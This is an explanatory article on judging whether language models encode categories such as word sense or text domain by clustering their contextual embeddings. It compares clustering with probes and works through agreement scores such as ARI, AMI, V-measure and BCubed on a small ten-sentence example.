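# Unsupervised clustering of contextual embeddings as evidence of encoded categories

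## Contextual embeddings, clusters and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Nothing in the training text labels a word as a noun, a sentence as legal prose, or one "bank" as a river's edge and another as a lender. To find out whether a model has formed such categories anyway, researchers can use unsupervised clustering, which groups the vectors by their positions alone, and then compare the groups with the categories. The more common method is to train a classifier, known as a probe, on labelled vectors and report its accuracy. Which method gives better evidence depends on what "encoded" means and on how strictly researchers keep the labels out of the clustering.

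### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

A static embedding is a vector that represents a word in every context. The best-known system that produces static embeddings is word2vec, from 2013. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give the example sentences "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Word2vec uses the same vector for "bank" in both, which blends the two meanings. A contextual embedding is the vector that a particular layer of a language model computes for a word or text in its context.

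Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer starts from static vectors too. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a fixed vector for each, and adds information about the token's position. At this stage, often called layer 0, "bank" has the same vector in both sentences apart from the position information. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a test on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. "Current" has the same layer-0 vector in physics and in banking, so if its occurrences separate by subject in later layers, the separation must come from the surrounding words.

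The mixing happens in a step called attention. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in view, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function). The result is the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

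$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer adds this result to the vector that "bank" already had and passes the sum through a small network that treats each position separately. If "river" has a large weight, it contributes to the new vector for "bank". The next layer repeats the operation on these mixed vectors. BERT-base, a much-studied model with 12 layers, produces 13 vectors of 768 numbers for each token, counting layer 0.

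BERT is an encoder, so its attention covers the whole sentence. GPT-2 and most chat models are decoders, in which attention covers only the token itself and the tokens before it. In a decoder, the vector for "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" depends only on "The bank". The word "river" comes too late to affect it, but can affect the vectors of later words. Clusters of decoder vectors taken at an ambiguous word can therefore reflect only that word and the text before it.

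Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary across contexts, using the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between its occurrences. In BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, this similarity fell towards the upper layers. The measure had to be corrected because the vectors in these models lie in a narrow cone; in GPT-2's last layer, even two random words have a similarity close to 1. After the correction, a single static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. "The", "of" and "to" were among the words that varied most, so not all of this variation reflects word sense.

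The upward trend also does not always continue to the last layer. In GPT-2 and two newer decoders, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, Scott and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word's two meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers and become somewhat closer again near the output. A study that uses only the last layer, as many do, may miss the layers where the meanings are best separated.

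To cluster whole sentences, researchers need one vector per sentence, and they get it by pooling, which means combining the token vectors. The usual choice is the mean:

$$\vec{s}_\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\ell(s,i)$$

where $f_\ell(s,i)$ is the vector of token $i$ of sentence $s$ at layer $\ell$. In the muddy-river sentence, with its seven words, the vector of "bank" makes up about a seventh of the mean, so such an average suits properties that the whole sentence shares, like its topic. Pooling also happens below the word level when the model has split a word into pieces. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, average the pieces; Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, takes the last piece as the word.

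### How clustering algorithms form groups

The simplest common algorithm is k-means. The user chooses k, the number of clusters, and the algorithm places k centres, often on randomly chosen vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until no vector changes cluster. Suppose the vectors for six occurrences of "bank" lay on a line at 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the vector at 1 is assigned to the first centre, so the second centre moves to 6.4, the mean of the other five. The vectors at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre and join its cluster, which moves the centres to 2 and 9, where they stay.

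Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between vectors and their centres,

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2,$$

or leaves it unchanged, where $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that holds $x_i$. The procedure can still stop at a poor solution after an unlucky start. Berger, clustering BERT's word vectors with k set to 50, ran it from several starts and kept the result with the lowest sum. Because the border between two clusters always runs halfway between their centres, k-means suits compact, roughly round groups of similar width. It tends to cut a long thin group in two, and it hands the edge of a wide group to a tight neighbour.

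A Gaussian mixture model is more flexible about cluster shape. It treats the data as coming from k bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre, a share of the data, and a covariance matrix that describes how far the cloud stretches in each direction, so the clusters can be ellipses of different sizes and tilts. The fitting procedure computes the probability that each cloud produced each vector, then re-estimates the clouds from all the vectors, weighted by those probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving. The assignments are soft, meaning a sentence can belong 70% to one cluster and 30% to another. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, chose the method for this reason, since a sentence may mix several domains.

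This flexibility requires estimating many parameters in high dimensions. For vectors of 768 numbers, one unrestricted covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, far more than the number of sentences in most such studies. Researchers therefore often restrict the matrix or first compress the vectors, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

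Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until k remain or the closest two are more than a set distance apart. The shape of the resulting clusters depends on how one defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members. It can find long, winding clusters, but a few stray points can also join two groups that should stay separate. Complete linkage uses the distance between their furthest members and tends to produce compact clusters. Ward's method chooses the merger that adds least to the sum of squares above, so, like k-means, it tends to produce round clusters.

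All these algorithms will return clusters from almost any data. K-means set to find two clusters will split the vectors for "bank" into two groups even if they form a single uniform cloud. The evidence has to come from comparing the clusters with reference labels, the human-defined categories that the researcher brings in after clustering.

### Probes and the case for leaving labels out

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled embeddings to predict a category while the language model stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses $f_\ell(x)$ for the vector that the model produces from an input $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $g$ for the probe that maps this vector to a property $z$. In the running example, a researcher would label a few hundred occurrences of "bank" as river or money, fit a linear classifier to their vectors, and count its correct answers on new sentences.

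Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the vectors encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. If the vectors preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In practice, a small neural network that labelled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy also reached 92.8% when each word had a random tag.

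A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the target category. Many words almost always occur as one part of speech. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a part-of-speech probe may therefore predict the grammatical category from the word's identity.

Clustering seems to avoid the first problem because the algorithm does not use labels. *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) argues for working without labels because, with a supervised probe, it is hard to tell whether a property is intrinsic to the embedding or imposed by the supervision. Gupta and colleagues call their label-free method "arguably a less biased way" to find linguistic structure. Berger adds that supervised probes only confirm or reject hypotheses the researcher already has.

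Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) argue in *Asking without Telling* that if clusters formed without labels match a known category, that is strong evidence that the category is salient in the vectors. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the category is absent, because clusters tend to follow whatever varies most, often the identity of the word, and can miss a subtler category that the vectors also encode.

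None of this shows whether the clusters reflect the category itself or something correlated with it. If every river sentence in a sample came from a geography textbook, k-means could separate the textbook sentences from the rest, and the clusters would still match the two meanings of "bank" perfectly.

### Three senses of "encoded"

Much of the disagreement arises because "encoded" has several meanings. It can mean that a category can be decoded from the embeddings, that it organises them, or that the model uses it, and each meaning calls for a different test.

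| Sense | What it means for "bank" | Method that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier trained on labelled examples can tell river from money in new sentences | Probing |
| Organising | The occurrences fall into main groups that match the two meanings | Clustering |
| Used | Changing the vector's information about the meaning changes what the model predicts | Intervention |

A category that organises the vectors is normally decodable as well, since the nearest cluster centre already predicts it. But a decodable category often doesn't organise the vectors. For example, suppose the vectors for "bank" have two coordinates. The first is +10 in news reports and −10 in novels, the second is +1 for the river and −1 for money, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can read the meaning from the second coordinate without error. But k-means with two clusters groups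 the vectors by text type rather than meaning, because this leaves each vector at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster centre, while grouping by meaning would leave it at 100.

Real models show something similar. Shen and colleagues reversed the usual probe by predicting a model's vectors from known features, then removing one feature at a time and measuring how much more of the variance went unexplained. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing the phonetic features left more of the variance unexplained than removing the speaker did. They warn that the ranking depends partly on how rich each feature set is. A feature that explains much of the variance also doesn't necessarily organise the vectors, since it can spread them out smoothly without forming separate groups.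 Still, the result is good evidence that a feature can be easier to decode than another and play a smaller role in the geometry.

Belinkov stresses that a probe can reveal a correlation between vectors and a property without showing that the property affects the model's predictions, and the same is true of a cluster. The usual way to test for such an effect, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), is to remove or change the information and see whether later computations change as expected. Scott and colleagues do this by activation patching, in which they copy a vector from one sentence into the model's processing of another and record the new predictions. They report that late-layer differences between meanings still determine the output even though the vectors have moved closer together, so a model can use a distinction that distance-based methods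 detect only weakly.

Their published example also shows that the test needs care. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank", so a decoder produces the same vector at that word in both sentences, and swapping the two vectors cannot change anything.

Philosophers and neuroscientists make similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish representations as information, as usable and as used. Linear decoding falls under "usable" in their scheme, which has no exact counterpart to organising. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises two criteria from the philosopher Harding: that activations carry information about a property, and that the system uses this information in its task. Clustering results bear on the first criterion but do not show whether the second is met.

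### The common procedure, and where labels get in

Aharoni and Goldberg used a method that is now standard. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, the Koran and software manuals), ran them through several models, and averaged the last-layer token vectors of each sentence. They fitted Gaussian mixtures with 5, 10 and 15 clusters, and only then compared the clusters with the sources. Studies of single words differ mainly in using one token's vector instead of a sentence average.

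The clustering step in such a study uses no labels, but other steps often do, beginning with the choice of texts. Equal samples from five very different sources already contain the category that the clusters should reveal, and make it easier to find than a random web crawl would. Researchers can also change the definition of the category to suit the result, which is why Marques and colleagues fix the subject categories for each word before they compute any vectors.

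Knowledge of the categories can also enter through the number of clusters, which Gupta and colleagues set to the true number of tags. For their experiment on phrase types, they also took the phrase boundaries from human annotation, so the method had to sort phrases that people had already marked out. In one version of their part-of-speech experiment, they added features built from three-letter pieces of words because earlier work had shown that spelling and word endings help with that task. This choice relied on knowledge of the category, although the algorithm received no labels.

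Layer and pooling are the easiest choices to overlook. Gupta and colleagues tried several combinations of layers and several ways of pooling word pieces, and kept averaging because it worked best for their tasks. If "best" means closest to the reference labels, then the labels were used to choose the vectors. Twelve layers and three kinds of pooling give 36 versions, and the highest of 36 scores will overstate how well the method works. This is far less supervision than a probe receives (a linear probe for 45 parts of speech fits 34,560 weights to labelled data when the vectors have 768 numbers), but it can still decide a close comparison. Aharoni and Goldberg avoided the layer search by using only the last layer, and Marques and colleagues report every layer. Repeated runs of k-means raise the same issue. Keeping the run with the lowest sum of squares, as Berger did, needs no labels, but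 keeping the run that best matches the categories requires them.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. The second step resembles k-means, but the averages came from sentences that people had labelled by sense, so the method is a very simple probe. Its success shows that word sense is decodable, but doesn't show whether the occurrences would have fallen into those groups without the labels.

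## How agreement between clusters and labels is measured

After clustering, the researcher counts how often each reference label occurs in each cluster and converts the table of counts into a score. The choice of score can decide the result. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested several systems that group a word's occurrences by meaning. On one widely used benchmark, a different system came out best on each of four scores.

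Ten sentences are enough to show how this happens. Six come from legal texts and four from medical ones, and a researcher clusters them in three ways:

| Clustering | Clusters |
|---|---|
| A | {5 law, 1 medical}, {1 law, 3 medical} |
| B | {3 law}, {2 law}, {1 law, 1 medical}, {2 medical}, {1 medical} |
| C | {6 law, 4 medical} |

Clustering A separates the two subjects with two mistakes. B spreads them over five clusters, only one of which mixes the subjects, and C does not separate them at all. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of items, $n_{ij}$ the number of items in cluster $i$ with label $j$, $a_i$ the size of cluster $i$, and $b_j$ the size of category $j$.

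### Purity and one-to-one accuracy

To compute purity, the researcher names each cluster after its most common label and counts the items whose own label matches that name:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij}$$

Purity is also called many-to-one accuracy, because several clusters can share the same label. A has a purity of (5 + 3)/10 = 0.80, B has (3 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.90, and C has 0.60.

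B comes first because splitting a cluster can never lower purity. The largest label counts in the two parts add up to at least the largest count in the whole. If every sentence has its own cluster, purity is 1. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) explain in *V-Measure* that purity measures homogeneity (each cluster holds only one category) but not completeness (each category falls in only one cluster). Low purity scores can mislead too, since C's 0.60 is just the share of law sentences in the sample.

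One-to-one accuracy lets each category name only one cluster. The researcher tries every such pairing $\sigma$ of clusters with categories, keeps the best, and counts all items in leftover clusters as errors:

$$\text{one-to-one accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\max_{\sigma}\sum_i n_{i\,\sigma(i)}$$

A stays at 0.80 and C at 0.60, but B falls to 0.50 because only {3 law} and {2 medical} are assigned a label. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance* lists 1 minus this accuracy and the adjusted Rand index as the two most common criteria for clustering algorithms.

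Scores that match clusters with categories don't reflect how the items outside the match are distributed. In an example from Rosenberg and Hirschberg, two clustering solutions each group three categories of five items into three clusters, and each cluster contains three items from its matched category. The other two items in each cluster come from two different categories in the first solution and from the same category in the second. One-to-one accuracy is 0.6 for both solutions, although the clusters in the second are less mixed.

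### V-measure and normalised mutual information

Entropy offers a way to count the whole table. The entropy of the labels, $H_L=-\sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\log_2\frac{b_j}{N}$, measures how uncertain the label of a randomly chosen item is. For six law and four medical sentences it is 0.97 bits. The entropy of the clusters, $H_K$, has the same formula with $a_i$ in place of $b_j$. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the label that disappears once one knows the cluster:

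$$I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

It comes to 0.26 bits for A, 0.77 for B and 0 for C. Rosenberg and Hirschberg define homogeneity as $h=I/H_L$ and completeness as $c=I/H_K$, and take the harmonic mean of the two:

$$V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}=\frac{2I}{H_L+H_K}$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is the mutual information $I$ divided by a combination of the two entropies. If that combination is the arithmetic mean, NMI equals V-measure. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) uses the geometric mean, and other papers divide by the larger entropy. For clustering B, NMI is 0.48 with the arithmetic mean, 0.52 with the geometric mean and 0.34 with the larger entropy, so an NMI reported without its formula is hard to compare with other scores.

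V-measure includes completeness but still favours many small clusters. B has a homogeneity of 0.79 and a completeness of 0.34, which gives it a V-measure of 0.48, while A's V-measure is only 0.26. Even the useless clustering with one sentence per cluster has a V-measure of 0.45.

Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, constructed a clearer case with 100 items in ten equal categories. A clustering in which seven of the ten items in every cluster belong together has a V-measure of 0.587, while putting each item in its own cluster gives 0.667. All 30 people they asked preferred the first clustering. They propose replacing V-measure with a distance called NVI, which is the sum of the entropy of the labels given the clusters and the entropy of the clusters given the labels, divided by $H_L$. NVI is 0 for a perfect clustering and 1 for a single cluster, and it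 ranks their example correctly. On the ten sentences it has the opposite weakness. It ranks C first, with a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.47 for A and 1.73 for B, even though C reveals no categories.

### Counting pairs and correcting for chance

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of items on which the clusters and the labels agree, meaning that both put the two items together or both keep them apart. Ten sentences form 45 pairs. Clustering A agrees with the labels on 29 of them, a Rand index of 0.64, and clustering B agrees on 28, which gives 0.62. A random grouping would also agree with the labels on many pairs, so these values are less impressive than they sound.

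Vinh and colleagues measured how much chance contributes to agreement scores. They fixed a "true" clustering, generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters, k, and averaged the scores. Both the Rand index and NMI rose steadily with k, though no random clustering was any better than another. The effect on NMI was largest when there were few items per cluster. Comparing k = 3 with k = 7 on such a score is therefore biased toward k = 7.

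To remove this head start, one subtracts the score expected by chance and rescales:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}$$

The usual meaning of "chance" here is the permutation model. It keeps the sizes of all clusters and categories but shuffles the labels over the items. Applied to the Rand index, this gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI). With $S=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$ for the pairs that share both cluster and label, $P=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}$ for those that share a cluster, and $Q=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}$ for those that share a label:

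$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-PQ/\binom{N}{2}}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/\binom{N}{2}}$$

In clustering A, 13 pairs share both a cluster and a category. There are 21 pairs within clusters and 21 within categories, so the number expected by chance is 21 × 21/45 = 9.8, and ARI is (13 − 9.8)/(21 − 9.8) = 0.29. In B, 5 pairs share both, compared with 2.8 expected by chance, so ARI is (5 − 2.8)/(13.5 − 2.8) = 0.21. In C, every pair within a category shares a cluster, but the same number is expected by chance, so ARI is 0.

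The adjusted mutual information (AMI) of Vinh and colleagues applies the same correction to $I$. Under the permutation model, the number of items with label $j$ in cluster $i$ follows the distribution for drawing $a_i$ balls without replacement from an urn with $b_j$ marked ones. The expected mutual information is therefore

$$E[I]=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{n}\frac{n}{N}\log_2\!\left(\frac{N n}{a_i b_j}\right)\frac{\binom{b_j}{n}\binom{N-b_j}{a_i-n}}{\binom{N}{a_i}}$$

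and, if one normalises by the arithmetic mean,

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12(H_L+H_K)-E[I]}$$

Clustering B has 0.77 bits of mutual information with the labels, but chance alone would produce more than half of that, since the expected value with shuffled labels is 0.43 bits. For clustering A, the expected value is 0.09 of 0.26 bits.

The two corrected scores still disagree. ARI is higher for A, but AMI is higher for B (0.29, against 0.19 for A). ARI penalises B for separating 16 of the 21 same-subject pairs, while AMI gives B more credit for its four clusters that contain only one subject. If AMI is normalised by the larger entropy instead, A is slightly ahead, with 0.189 against 0.187 for B. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, describe the choice of score for a given situation as an open problem and the existing guidelines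 as sparse. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend the normalised information distance for general use. This is 1 minus the ratio of the mutual information to the larger entropy, and it also has a chance-corrected form.

Chance gives an adjusted score of 0 on average, but individual shuffles of the labels score above or below that. There are 210 ways to assign six law labels and four medical labels to the ten sentences, and clustering A would reach an ARI of 0.29 or more in 40 of them (19%). Ten sentences are therefore too few to show that an ARI of 0.29 reflects more than chance. Vinh and colleagues derive the variance of the mutual information for a formal test, but a test using a thousand random shuffles works for any score.

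The correction for chance has drawn objections. The permutation model assumes fixed cluster sizes, which real clustering algorithms don't maintain. Vinh and colleagues concede this but found that the average adjusted score stayed very close to 0 even for random clusterings of varying sizes. Rosenberg and Hirschberg cite simulations in which the baseline varied from 0.5 to 0.95, and doubt that equal increases in the score still mean equal improvement after normalisation. An ARI of 0.4 is better than one of 0.2, but not necessarily twice as good.

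### BCubed, and how a single cluster can win

BCubed starts from the individual item. An item's precision is the share of its cluster that carries its label, and its recall is the share of its category that sits in its cluster. Both counts include the item itself. Averaged over all items, they are

$$P_{B}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}^2}{a_i},\qquad R_{B}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}^2}{b_j},\qquad F_1=\frac{2P_BR_B}{P_B+R_B}$$

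Each of the five law sentences in A's first cluster has a precision of 5/6, because five of the cluster's six sentences are law, and a recall of 5/6, because the cluster contains five of the six law sentences. Averaged over all ten sentences, A's precision and recall are both 0.683, and so is its BCubed F1. B has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.38, which gives an F1 of 0.54. C puts every sentence in one cluster, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.52. Its F1 is 0.684, slightly higher than A's.

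This happens because BCubed F1 has no correction for chance. A single cluster always has perfect recall, and its precision is the sum of the squared category shares, here $0.6^2+0.4^2$. That sum rises as the categories become more unequal. If 90% of the sentences were labeled law, a single cluster would have an F1 of 0.90. Word senses are often that unequal, and Mosolova and colleagues found no unsupervised method that beats one cluster per word on this score.

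| Score | A | B | C (one cluster) | One cluster per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| V-measure | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AMI (arithmetic mean) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| ARI | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| BCubed F1 | 0.683 | 0.54 | 0.684 | 0.33 |

Only ARI and AMI give both trivial clusterings a score of 0.

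### The four conditions of Amigó and colleagues

Mosolova and colleagues nevertheless chose BCubed F1 as their main score, partly because it meets four conditions that Amigó and colleagues proposed for any score comparing clusters with labels. Each condition describes two clusterings that differ in one respect and requires the better one to score strictly higher.

An agreement score satisfies homogeneity if it rises when a mixed cluster splits into its categories, and completeness if it rises when two clusters that contain only the same category merge.

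Under the rag-bag condition, adding an item that belongs nowhere to a mixed cluster should lower the score less than adding it to a pure one. Suppose one cluster holds four law sentences, another holds four sentences from four unrelated sources, and a cookery sentence is in a cluster of its own. BCubed precision meets the condition. If the cookery sentence joins the law cluster, the four law sentences each drop from 1 to 0.8 and the cookery sentence drops from 1 to 0.2, a total loss of 1.6. If it joins the mixed cluster, it drops by the same amount, but the other four sentences drop only from 0.25 to 0.2, so the total loss is 1. Entropy-based scores penalize both placements equally, because the entropy that a stray item adds depends on the size of the cluster and not on how mixed the cluster already was.

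The size-versus-quantity condition requires that one small error in a large cluster lower the score less than many errors in small clusters. For example, a perfect clustering might have one cluster of five law sentences and four clusters of two sentences each, one for each other category. Removing one sentence from the law cluster breaks four pairs, and so does splitting all four small clusters. The Rand index and ARI therefore fall equally in both cases, but BCubed recall, summed over sentences, falls by 1.6 in the first case and 4 in the second.

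| Score | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size against quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | yes | no | no | no |
| Rand index, ARI | yes | yes | no | no |
| V-measure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed precision | yes | no | yes | no |
| BCubed recall | no | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed F1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mosolova and colleagues also list NMI as failing completeness, but this is not true of every version. Merging two clusters of the same category leaves $I$ unchanged and lowers $H_K$, so any NMI that divides by the arithmetic or geometric mean of the entropies rises if $I$ is above 0. If NMI divides by the larger entropy instead, and that is $H_L$, the merge does not change the score.

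BCubed F1 is the only score in the table that meets all four conditions, yet it still ranks C above A. This can happen because the conditions don't cover chance agreement or trivial clusterings. They describe what a user wants from a good grouping, such as search results sorted by topic. For evidence that a model encodes a category, it matters more that a clustering with no information about the category scores 0. ARI and AMI are better main scores for that purpose, even though they fail the rag-bag condition.

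### Silhouette, a score without labels

The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are, using only the vectors. For an item, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its mean distance to the other members of its group and $d_{\text{near}}$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{near}}-d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\,d_{\text{near}})}$$

An item's silhouette lies between −1 and 1, and the score of a clustering is the mean over all items. A high score means the groups are compact and well separated, but it doesn't show what the items in each group have in common. In the earlier example of "bank", where one coordinate was ±10 for text type and the other ±1 for meaning, grouping the vectors by text type gives a silhouette of 0.95, and grouping them by meaning gives about 0.1.

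Researchers can also skip the clustering and compute the silhouette with the reference labels as the groups. The score then depends on the labels and shows how far apart the labelled categories lie. Marques and colleagues use it this way for words such as "current" that recur across subjects, and they warn against pooling three or more subjects in one calculation. Because $d_{\text{near}}$ refers only to the nearest other group, two neighbouring subjects lower each other's scores while a remote one looks well separated.

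Marques and colleagues compute one silhouette per pair of subjects because a score pooled over all subjects cannot show how well any particular two separate. They argue this without measuring it, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose two occurrences of "current" from physics lie at 0 and 2 on a line, two from geography at 5 and 7, and two from economics at 30 and 32. Physics and economics on their own have a silhouette of 0.93. When geography is added, the physics occurrences average only 0.58 and the economics occurrences 0.92, although none of them has moved. The pooled score for physics correctly shows that it has a close neighbour, but not how well it separates from economics.

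### Choosing the number of clusters

Many studies set the number of clusters, k, to the number of categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compared k-means clusters with human categories such as furniture and birds. They used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments. Across more than 40 models, contextual embeddings reached an average AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Setting k this way makes one-to-one accuracy meaningful and avoids a search for k, but this choice and the choice of the best layer both use information from the labels.

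A larger k is appropriate when categories have real subdivisions. If the model separates contracts from statutes, using two clusters may group one of them with medicine, while using five can keep all three apart. With a larger k, the researcher should expect low completeness and look at how homogeneous the clusters are. Aharoni and Goldberg used 5, 10 and 15 clusters for five sources, so their results cover both a k equal to the number of sources and a larger k. But purity at 15 clusters is not comparable with purity at 5, because splitting clusters can raise purity by chance. Shuffling the labels shows how large this effect is. In the ten-sentence example, shuffled labels give an average purity of 0.64 with A's cluster sizes and 0.76 with B's. A's purity is therefore 0.16 above chance and B's is 0.14 above, so B no longer scores higher than A.

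Another way is to choose k from the vectors themselves. One can compute the silhouette for a range of values and keep the k that scores highest. But the silhouette needs at least two clusters, so this method can never show that a word has only one sense. It also favors compact, round clusters, as k-means does. Vinh and colleagues discuss a method based on stability, which clusters the data many times at each k, for instance on slightly altered samples, and chooses the k at which the results agree best with one another. They show that this method also needs a chance-corrected score, because with NMI even random clusterings seem to agree more as k grows.

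Some researchers tune k and other settings on a few labels. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (Liétard, Denis and Keller, 2024) used the labels for 10% of its concepts this way. This use of labels is disclosed and limited, and much better than trying every k and publishing the best score on the evaluation data. But the results show only what clustering can find with a little guidance from labels.

### Unequal categories and disputed labels

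Unequal category sizes affect the corrected scores too. Suppose a corpus has 80 legal, 10 medical and 10 religious sentences, and the clustering isolates the legal sentences but puts all the others in one cluster. ARI is still 0.95, because it is computed over pairs of sentences, and the legal sentences form 3,160 pairs while the medical and religious ones form only 45 each. BCubed F1 is also 0.95, and V-measure is 0.88. The failure to separate medical from religious sentences shows only in the table of counts, or in BCubed precision calculated separately for each category, which is 1 for legal and 0.5 for the other two.

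Equal samples, as in Aharoni and Goldberg's study, avoid the problem but make the corpus less natural. In studies of single words, the same question arises when averaging scores over words. Mosolova and colleagues criticise Liétard and colleagues for an average BCubed F1 of 80% in which every word counts equally, however often it occurs, and instead weight each word by its frequency. A plain average measures how well a method does on a typical word. A weighted average measures how well it sorts a typical occurrence in a corpus, but a few very frequent words can dominate the result.

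All these scores treat the labels as correct, but people disagree about the labels for many categories. Dictionaries differ in how finely they divide senses, and Mosolova and colleagues point out that an evaluation against one inventory depends on that inventory's level of detail. Changing the level of detail can reverse the ranking of two clusterings. Suppose a second annotator divides the six law sentences into three statutes and three contracts. The statutes are the {3 law} cluster in B, and the law sentence that A puts with the medical ones is a contract. Although the vectors and clusters haven't changed, A's ARI falls from 0.29 to 0.13 and B's rises from 0.21 to 0.46.

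Some items have more than one correct label, or belong to a category only to a degree. In the psychology data that Shani and colleagues use, a dress is typical clothing and a Band-Aid barely counts. Liétard and colleagues let words belong to several clusters and use an extended form of BCubed, which also checks whether two words share the right number of clusters. *Fuzzy V-Measure* (2014) finds that entropy-based scores generally work less well as ambiguity increases, and adapts V-measure to ambiguous items. When two people have labelled the same items, a simpler remedy is to compute the ARI between their labels. If that ARI is 0.7, a clustering that scores 0.65 against one annotator is about as close to that annotator as the other annotator is, so the missing 0.35 is weak evidence about the model.

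### What a study should report

Every such study should report ARI and AMI and state which normaliser AMI uses. These are the scores that average 0 when a clustering carries no information about the labels, and a disagreement between them shows that the result depends on how one weighs large groups against pure ones. BCubed precision and recall are worth reporting separately because they show whether the clusters mix categories or split them, which F1 alone does not. Purity is easy to understand, but it should be reported alongside the purity obtained with shuffled labels.

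Researchers should fix the values of k, the number of clusters, before looking at the labels. Sensible choices include the number of categories, two or three times that number, and a value chosen from the vectors alone. They should report the results for every k, not only the best. For algorithms with random starts, they should report either the spread over several runs or the run selected by a criterion that doesn't use the labels.

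Three trivial comparisons are easy to compute: all items in one cluster, each item in its own cluster, and the actual clusters with shuffled labels. Repeated shuffles also show how often chance produces a score at least as high as the real one. Comparisons with static embeddings and untrained models test where the clusters come from, not whether the score is sound. Papers should also publish the full table of clusters against categories, because readers can compute every score except the silhouette from it. For clustering A, the report would read: k = 2, ARI 0.29, AMI 0.19, BCubed precision and recall both 0.68 (against 0.52 and 1 for a single cluster), purity 0.80 against 0.64 for shuffled labels, and an ARI at least this high in 19% of shuffles.

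## Clustering sentences from known sources: text domain

Machine translation research usually defines a text domain by its source, so all sentences from one corpus count as one domain. Aharoni and Goldberg objected that this definition is too simple, since one source can contain several kinds of text and two sources can contain the same kind. They predicted that language models would form domains of their own, because texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts.

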